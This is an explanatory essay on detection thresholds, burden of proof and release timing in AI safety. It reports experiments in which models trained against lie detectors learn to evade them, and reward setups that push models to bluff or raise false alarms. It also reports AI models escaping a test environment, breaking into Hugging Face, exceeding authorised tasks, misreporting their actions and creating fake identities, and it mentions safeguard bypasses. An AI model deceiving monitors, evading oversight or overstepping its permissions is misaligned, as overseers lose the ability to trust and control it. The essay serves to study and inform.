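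The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Their likelihood of accepting new reminders didn't decline over the months.

If the extra reminders caused the drop, a clinician who gets three per visit would act on fewer in total after getting a fourth, because 4 × 0.7 is 2.8, which is less than 3. The median clinician in the study got 3.2 reminders per visit. The calculation is rough because the researchers compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have had harder jobs in ways that the adjustment for patients' illnesses didn't capture.

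Ignoring alerts does no harm if the ignored alerts need no action. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to bedside alarms, but less than one minute when the alarm required action, according to the CHOP Research Institute. The nurses could apparently tell many of the important alarms from the rest.

Other hospitals have had worse results. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts and mainly positive effects in 14. Some staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline, and some switched alarms off. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This figure reflects nurses' perceptions, so it doesn't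 show how many patients were harmed.

The case for a lower threshold depends on whether staff can quickly tell real alarms from false ones. A nurse can check an alarm by glancing at the patient, but someone checking an AI agent for sabotage may have to read a long transcript to tell whether an alert is real. Extra false alarms are then more likely to take time away from real ones.

### What a model learns from a missed lie

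When a company only monitors a model, the harm from a missed lie, if any, is limited to that lie. The model doesn't change, so the detector has the same chance of catching the next one. In training, the detector's output affects which answers the model will give more often. If the detector misses a lie and the lie earns a high score, training makes similar lies more likely. Even a lie that would have harmed nobody can teach the model how to avoid detection.

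Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with 65,000 examples. Each example contained background information for an AI assistant, a question, and two possible replies, one true and one false. In one example, a company's app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asked whether anything unusual had happened.

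The researchers trained a probe on 5 percent of the examples to recognise lies, then simulated two kinds of people who label answers for training. Cheap labellers preferred lies that they didn't recognise, while expensive ones recognised lies and preferred the truth. The researchers sent any answer that the probe flagged to an expensive labeller. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and these scores determined how often the simulated labellers preferred each answer.

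The researchers then trained models on these preferences in two ways. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, a second model scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In DPO, the model learns from ready-made pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows three of the trained models, most of them based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small LLM.

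| Training method | Detection rate during labelling | Share of final answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies rose sharply to over 85 percent once the detection rate fell below roughly 0.7. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

GRPO models began lying at a detection rate so high that the average lie scores less than the truth. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, the average lie scores 2 − 3*d*, which is lower than the score for the truth whenever *d* is above one-third. At 70 percent detection, the average is −0.1. But a GRPO model can try different wordings, find the ones that escape detection and repeat them for a score of 2 each time. A DPO model gets much less practice at this.

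A very good detector helps partly because it leaves few undetected lies in the training data, so the scoring model has little chance to learn that such lies get the highest score. Cundy and Gleave also made models more honest by increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while with a weak one about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies.

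Limiting false alarms can therefore backfire in training. When the probe was set to flag 0.1 percent of true answers, it caught about 68 percent of lies. At 1 percent, it caught about 91 percent. A developer who chose the lower false-alarm rate to save on expensive labellers could end up with a model that lies most of the time.

This response strengthens the case for a low threshold but weakens the case for training with a poor detector. A detector that catches 57 percent of lies can be useful for monitoring, but a model trained against it may lie in ways it rarely catches, and the developer would then lose it as a monitor too. In the experiment, many of the surviving lies still looked more suspicious than true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them while raising more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for lies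 that evade the detector.

### Later experiments on training with detectors

In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the danger didn't grow with model size. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a similar method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With the detector set to catch 99 percent of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34 percent of the smallest model's answers and 14 percent of the largest's.

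Detectors trained on a different kind of conversation flagged far more true answers. For one family of models, the false-alarm rate exceeded 30 percent at a 90 percent detection rate. Sending all those answers to experts would be expensive. But when the researchers penalised every flagged answer without review, models became about as honest as before, even with detectors that flagged up to half of true answers. This suggests that false alarms harm training much less than misses do. The researchers didn't check whether penalising true answers harmed the models in other ways.

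*Features as Rewards* (2026) reports another success, using probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing invented claims. Hallucinations fell by 58 percent when the system could also choose the best of 32 attempts. The probes measured activity in the original model rather than the one being trained, which may have made them harder to fool. A model that invents a fact may not be trying to hide it, so this result is only indirect evidence about deception.

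The size of the developer's reward for catching a problem also matters. In one test in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model had to say whether a program was correct. To earn a reward *r* for reporting a bug, it had to give an input that made the program fail, which a computer could check. The answer "correct" earned a reward *b* even when the program had a bug, because nothing checked it.

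If the model's bug reports succeed with probability *p*, an honest report on a faulty program pays more on average when

*p* × *r* > *b*.

For a model whose reports work 70 percent of the time, *r* must be at least 1.43 times *b*. Across seven sets of conditions, including logic problems and school mathematics, the model never ended up bluffing nearly all the time in runs above this break-even point. In some runs slightly below it, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at proving its case before bluffing became its main behavior.

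But setting the reward for detecting a bug at three times the break-even amount caused the opposite mistake. Two models trained on code then called about half of the correct programs buggy. If developers reward detection too generously because misses are so bad, they can train a model to raise false alarms.

These experiments used small models or artificial tasks, so the exact break-even points probably won't apply to a leading chatbot. But they show that a detection rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Cooney and colleagues said that testing detectors under this kind of pressure is an important next step.

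### Where do blocked users go?

When a chatbot refuses a request, the person may turn to another model. In November 2026, a software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for security problems in a product the engineer was responsible for. Claude Code found one, but safeguards then stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several days and submit an identity document. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

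The engineer ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) argues that criminals lose nothing from such refusals because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. On this view, the safeguards mainly push honest users towards less guarded models.

Less guarded models exist. *SayDo* (2026) reports tests in which language models received hazardous instructions while controlling a robot step by step. Two open-weight models often acted without declining, Kimi K3 in 49 percent of these episodes and Qwen3.8-27B in 64 percent. Across 1,131 episodes, OpenAI's GPT models never gave way when the user pushed back after a refusal. The tests don't show how useful the open-weight models would be for a cyberattack.

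The main reply is that an attacker can't replace the most capable model if only that model can find the vulnerability or design the pathogen the attack depends on. The evidence from Fable 5 differs by task. Weaker models could find the software flaws in the Amazon report, but Anthropic thought Fable 5's help with biological weapons might be unavailable elsewhere.

If refusing an honest user costs $2 and helping an attacker costs $1 million, as assumed earlier, blocking is worthwhile when more than 1 request in 500,000 is dangerous. Now suppose 80 percent of blocked attackers switch to another model.

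| | Other model gives 10% of the help | Other model gives 90% of the help |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that refusing an attacker prevents | $920,000 | $280,000 |
| Blocking is worthwhile above | 1 dangerous request in 460,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

If 1 request in 300,000 is dangerous, the company should block when the alternative is weak and answer when it is strong.

But honest users can switch too. If the other model also halves what they lose from a refusal, the break-even point in the last column moves to 1 in 280,000. Alternatives favour answering only if they reduce the harm to honest users by a smaller proportion than they reduce the benefit of stopping attackers. That is plausible where a company forbids its staff to use unapproved models, since criminals have no such rules, but less plausible where the only alternative is hard to run or much less capable.

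One engineer's experience can't establish how often either group switches. A company's logs can also mislead it, because attackers who leave no longer appear in them. A fall in dangerous requests may mean that the safeguards deterred attacks or that people are planning them elsewhere. To tell the difference, the company could ask blocked customers what they did next and test whether other models would have completed the dangerous requests.

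### When a lower threshold does more harm

Limited staff can reverse the case for caution even if nobody loses trust, no model adapts and no user leaves. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agent sessions a week, and 20 of them are dangerous. Missing a dangerous session costs $100,000 on average and reviewing a session costs $20, so the cost ratio is 5,000. Reviews always correctly determine whether a session is dangerous. The detector is as good as the better factory alarm (*d′* = 2.6).

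Under the simple rule, the company would flag about 34 percent of harmless sessions and nearly all the dangerous ones. But its reviewers can read only 200 alerts a week, and they read them in no particular order.

| False-alarm rate per session | Alerts per week | Share that reviewers read | Dangerous sessions stopped | Harm from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 | 100% | 12.2 | $784,000 |
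| 1.8% | 193 | 100% | 13.9 | $615,000 |
| 5% | 516 | 39% | 6.4 | $1.36 million |
| 34% | 3,407 | 6% | 1.2 | $1.88 million |

Lowering the threshold helps until the reviewers are fully occupied. Beyond that point, the detector flags more dangerous sessions, but the reviewers stop fewer of them. At the simple rule's threshold, expected harm is about three times as high as at the threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent.

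The company could avoid most of this damage by having reviewers start with the most suspicious alerts. They would then stop about 14 dangerous sessions a week even at the lowest threshold. Hiring more reviewers would be better still. Reading all 3,407 alerts would cost about $68,000 a week and leave only $29,000 of expected harm, provided the reviewers stayed as careful with the last alert as with the first.

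## Who has to prove their case before a model is trained or released?

A company that has finished testing a new model rarely knows for certain whether it is dangerous, so what happens next depends on the default. The company can either go ahead unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or hold back until someone shows that it is safe. Most software follows the first default, and new medicines follow the second. If tests leave a 3 percent chance of serious harm, nobody has shown that the model is dangerous or that it is safe, so the company would release it under the first default and delay it under the second.

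### How a capability threshold moves the burden

AI companies use both defaults and switch between them as their models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Below the High threshold, OpenAI treats the model's own limitations as enough protection. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would be Critical for hacking if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

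The framework justifies this switch with some of the usual reasons for treating one error as worse than the other. It covers only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must not already be possible with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A company that waited for proof of such a danger might not get it until the disaster happened.

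Even with a threshold, a developer must decide what to do when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its tests hadn't shown that the model could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but the company could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons questions and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic would have needed proof that the model was below the threshold to release it without these safeguards.

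As with flags for deception, a cheap precaution needs less evidence. Suppose missing a real danger would cost $50 billion, and either of two precautions would prevent that loss. Adding safeguards for $10 million is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.02 percent, but halting the project, which would cost $1 billion, is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 2 percent. A company that can't rule out a danger, but thinks it only 1 percent likely, should add the safeguards and keep working.

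In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes the burden of proof depend on competition. Anthropic must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead over its rivals. The duty to delay can therefore end even if the model is just as dangerous as before.

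Each company also applies these rules to itself. At OpenAI, the people who have to supply the proof work for the people who decide whether it is good enough. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

### The company delays of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI hadn't noticed the break-in at the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one. Astra, a forthcoming model, had played no part in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical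 hacking abilities in the model, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead. The company said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety before.

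OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and paused only the work that didn't meet them. That seems a reasonable response to evidence that a model *may* be Critical, though the framework doesn't clearly provide for it. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had reported similar escapes during its own tests, so that claim deserves some scepticism.

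On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that in internal tests the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Both faults matter more in a model that works alone, and people expected this one to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

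OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned. In the meantime they could use GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. If the decision was a false alarm, customers lost only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra during those weeks.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. No incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against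 theft than it could yet provide, and the company would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Of these decisions, Anthropic's comes closest to waiting until safety is shown, because nobody had pointed to a specific fault in the model. It is also the hardest to check from outside. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Another thought that faking a pause would sacrifice the company's credibility for very little gain, but neither could point to evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not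 just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Governments can also shift the burden of proof. The US government did so three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several other groups had helped Anthropic test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. Amazon researchers then found a way past those safeguards, and their report reached the government.

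At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was export control, which normally restricts sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

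The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, officials feared that users would get past the safeguards and reach hacking abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous, and the Amazon report convinced them this would happen soon. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

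On 26 June the government let some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic had launched the model on its own judgement but needed the government's approval to bring it back.

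Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives objected to the order in an open letter, arguing that it could slow down the people who find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives examples of how such people can use these tools. Mozilla used Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested whether Mythos could combine minor bugs in the company's code into a serious attack.

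Those examples probably overstate what defenders lost in June. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 was already blocking a lot of routine defensive work. Defenders mainly lost the capabilities that Mythos 5 had and earlier models lacked, for two weeks at some US organisations and longer elsewhere. The damage to trust may last longer. A foreign bank that has seen the US government withdraw a model overnight has a reason to build its defences on a weaker or less closely monitored one. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, argued that this could also hurt the United States, since it relies on its allies' infrastructure.

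### Was it a false alarm?

The answer is almost certainly yes if the action is judged as a response to the technique Amazon reported. The flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and much weaker models could find them too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but CyberScoop also writes that "by all accounts" the abilities in the report were not cutting-edge.

The government may have been more worried that someone would next find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found one, but Anthropic itself expects that someone eventually will. The Amazon report was weak evidence that this was about to happen because, according to Anthropic, every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. If testers can find such a weakness in every dangerous model and in 95 percent of harmless ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio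 of only 1.05, which barely changes the odds of danger. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The remedy also suggests that the danger was small. Tom's Hardware points out that the new classifier intercepts the kind of request that was reported but doesn't change the model's abilities. Anthropic says government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that was true of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what justified switching off the model.

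The government was at best right about Mythos 5 for the wrong reason. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 was therefore more dangerous than it had seemed in June. But the government's order was about users tricking the model, and a filter for one kind of user request would do little to prevent actions the model takes without permission.

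### Why nobody can keep score

With Fable 5, outsiders could at least test other models and compare. Most decisions to hold back leave much less to go on.

| | The model would have done serious harm | The model would have done no serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Company releases it** | Serious harm | Nothing happens |
| **Company holds it back** | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

A pause that prevented a disaster looks like a needless one, so critics can call any successful pause a waste of time. A company that releases a model without incident can't be sure the model was safe either, because the company may have been lucky or the harm may come later.

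Counting needless pauses would be a poor test of judgement even if everyone could see the right-hand column. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, holding a model back is justified whenever its chance of being dangerous is above 2 percent. A company would be right to hold back every model with a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, even though 97 percent of those pauses would be needless.

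Checking the reasons for a delay is more useful. OpenAI still has GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could keep testing the model in a secure environment to find out whether it exceeds its authority as often as the first tests suggested. Anthropic could record in November which security tests it fails and publish in January whether it passes them. Such evidence can show whether the problem was real and whether the extra time helped to fix it, though it can't establish that a disaster would have happened.

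In 2022, Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Amodei says that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result and that "probably the world gained a few months", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic can roughly estimate the value of the customers it lost, but nobody knows what those months were worth, or whether the delay gained any time at all.

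### Who pays for each mistake

A developer loses sales when it holds back a harmless model, but most of the harm from releasing a dangerous one falls on other people. The cost of a wrong release relative to a wrong delay is therefore lower for the developer than for society, so the developer has a higher threshold for holding a model back.

Suppose delaying a harmless model would cost the developer $500 million in profit and its customers another $500 million in lost benefits. Releasing a dangerous model would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $48 billion.

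| Costs that count | Miss | False alarm | Hold back above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's own | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | 20% |
| Everyone's | $50 billion | $1 billion | 2% |
| The developer's, if it must pay for all the harm | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| The developer's, if it must pay for a tenth of the harm to others | $6.8 billion | $0.5 billion | 7% |

If the chance of danger is 10 percent, a developer that counts only its own costs will release the model, even though society would be better off if it waited. Competition widens this gap between the developer's interests and society's, because when customers switch to a rival during a delay, the developer loses the whole sale but the customers still get most of what they wanted.

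The gap can also nearly close if the model would be worth $10 billion to customers during the delay, perhaps because it speeds up medical research. The threshold that counts everyone's costs then rises to about 17 percent, close to the developer's own. The argument that companies release too early therefore depends on how much the public loses by waiting, which people who make the argument often leave out.

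Amodei argues that good safety practices attract staff and that rivals copy them to compete for recruits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they joined because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. This reduces what a company loses by delaying over a false alarm, since it gains something in return. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the effect on recruitment is real but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company racing to lead on safety also pushes others to race on capability.

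Anthropic also has to answer to new shareholders, who will share the cost of every delay. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company made its stock market debut eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

### Liability and outside approval

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would raise their private cost of a miss. In the table, full liability lowers the developer's threshold from 20 to 1 percent. That is slightly too cautious, because the developer still ignores what customers lose from a delay. Real liability would be weaker, because victims may be unable to trace a cyberattack to a particular model or prove that its developer was careless, and no company can pay out more than it has. If the developer expects to pay for only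 a tenth of the harm to others, its threshold is 7 percent, so it would still release some models it should hold back.

Amodei wants to keep the existing liability rules, under which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and doesn't think obeying an AI law should protect them from lawsuits. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability isn't enough by itself. Compensation arrives after the harm, and a big enough disaster might leave nobody to pay or receive it.

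The other approach is to let someone who doesn't profit from the release make the decision. In June Amodei proposed aircraft-style rules that would require outside testing for four kinds of danger and let the government block a release, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). By November he also wanted the government to be able to block training when a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

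By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would divide the burden of proof differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies could apparently go ahead unless the regulator found a reason to stop them.
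- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the company would have to make its case first.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

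A regulator needs information to use a power to block well, and the developer has most of it. This is the best argument for evaluators inside the companies. Requiring approval is another solution, since a developer that wants to release its model has to hand over the evidence. But if the regulator is short of staff, safe models will wait in a queue, and each week of waiting is in effect a false alarm, even though nobody decided to block them. A deadline would help, though legislators would then have to decide whether a model may go ahead if the regulator misses it.

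Regulators have skewed incentives too. Like officials who approve medicines, they would be blamed for a disaster but hear little from people who went without a useful product. The officials who ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 were barely affected by it. A complaint in CyberScoop by Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, about "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" suggests a partial remedy. A law could require the regulator to publish its evidence and its estimate of the harm a delay would cause, so that others could check both. On 12 June, Anthropic had only a letter that didn't explain what was wrong, and no such estimate to dispute.

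## What do formal models say about launching too early or too late?

A company that delays an ordinary model for six weeks loses some sales. If the model could cure most diseases, people would die waiting for it, and a miss would no longer be obviously worse than a false alarm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, however, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today could expect to live longer if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives fairly soon. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

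### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

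(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1 percent.

The usual threshold formula gives the same answer. In a miss, each person loses the 40 years they had left, and in a false alarm, they lose the 1,360 extra years they would have gained. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1/34, so the threshold for holding back is 1 / (1 + 1/34), or 97.1 percent. The false alarm is 34 times as bad as the miss because the model counts only the years that living people stand to gain or lose, whereas most arguments for caution assume that the miss is far worse.

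The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, a miss would be twice as bad as a false alarm and the cut-off would fall to one third. Bostrom told readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when risk is high.

The cut-off also assumes that everyone gets the treatment and that death is the worst outcome, and readers questioned both assumptions. If only 1 percent of people got the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years and the cut-off would be 25 percent. If failure meant living 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a success would be good, the cut-off would be 49 percent.

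### How long to wait

The choice is rarely now or never, because safety research can lower the risk while people wait. Let *p* be the current risk that launching kills everyone, and suppose it falls at a constant proportional rate *k*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Waiting a little longer has three effects, shown here per year and as shares of the long life at stake:

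- The launch becomes safer, which is worth *k* × *p*.
- Some people die first, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), since they lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded.
- Everyone else gets an extra year of ordinary life, which is worth *m*₁, or one year in 1,400.

Waiting is worthwhile when *kp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule to launch once the risk has fallen to

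*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀).

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.10, the reduction in risk from another year of waiting equals the loss through deaths when the risk is about 19 percent. Both are then about 2 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes roughly nine and a half years to fall to that level. At the start, another year of waiting removes about 5 points of risk and loses only 1.25 points through deaths.

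Bostrom derives the same rule with calculus in his appendix. In his tables, 10 percent progress means that the risk falls by exactly 10 percent each year, so *k* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The launch point is then 18.6 percent and the wait is 9.4 years, as in this selection from his results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
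| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The formula reproduces all of these. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that one entry elsewhere in the table is wrong. With a starting risk of 95 percent and 1 percent progress, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

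If launching at once carries a 50 percent risk, waiting 9.4 years raises people's average remaining life from 700 years to about 910. Waiting until the risk falls to 1 percent would take 37 years. By then 60 percent of people would have died of other causes, and the average would drop to about 570 years.

That last calculation probably overstates the deaths. The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right life expectancy, but most people die in old age, so far fewer of today's people would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the death rate during the wait were 1 percent a year, the formula would give a launch point of 8 percent and a wait of about 17 years, nearly twice as long.

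### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

If safety research barely lowers the risk, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. So as *k*, the rate at which the risk falls, approaches zero, the launch point (the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile) rises to 97.1 percent. This is the same cut-off as in the choice between launching now and never launching. With a starting risk of 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by at least about 2.4 percent a year.

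Fast progress makes waiting more valuable, but it also shortens the wait because the risk falls quickly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 99 percent a year, it is worth waiting until it reaches about 0.5 percent, which takes a year. The longest waits occur when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. From the same starting risk, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by around 8 percent a year.

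People who agree about the current risk can still disagree about a delay. In this model, someone who expects steady progress in alignment research has more reason to wait than someone who thinks the research is getting nowhere. The exception is when the risk is above 97.1 percent and there is no progress, in which case the best choice in the model is never to launch.

### What lengthens or shortens the wait

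The next table shows how the wait changes under different assumptions, for a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. The waits in the second and third rows come from the formula, and the rest come from Bostrom.

| Assumption | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 6% | 19.5 years |
| People would live 200 more years without it | 4% | 24 years |
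| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 15% | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, with life afterwards twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| The same discount, with life afterwards ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| The same discount, life twice as good, and extra years worth less and less | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years greatly reduces the benefit of superintelligence in the model. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years without it is worth 18. Superintelligence then makes the remaining life worth less than twice as much, instead of 35 times as much. If the risk is 50 percent and research can't reduce it, the best choice in the model changes from launching at once to never launching.

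Impatience can also favour an early launch, because impatient people want a better life sooner. If life after launch is no better than before, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

The last row uses a curve from health economics in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many remaining years, but would accept one that offered three times as many. People who would refuse both bets should wait longer than the table suggests.

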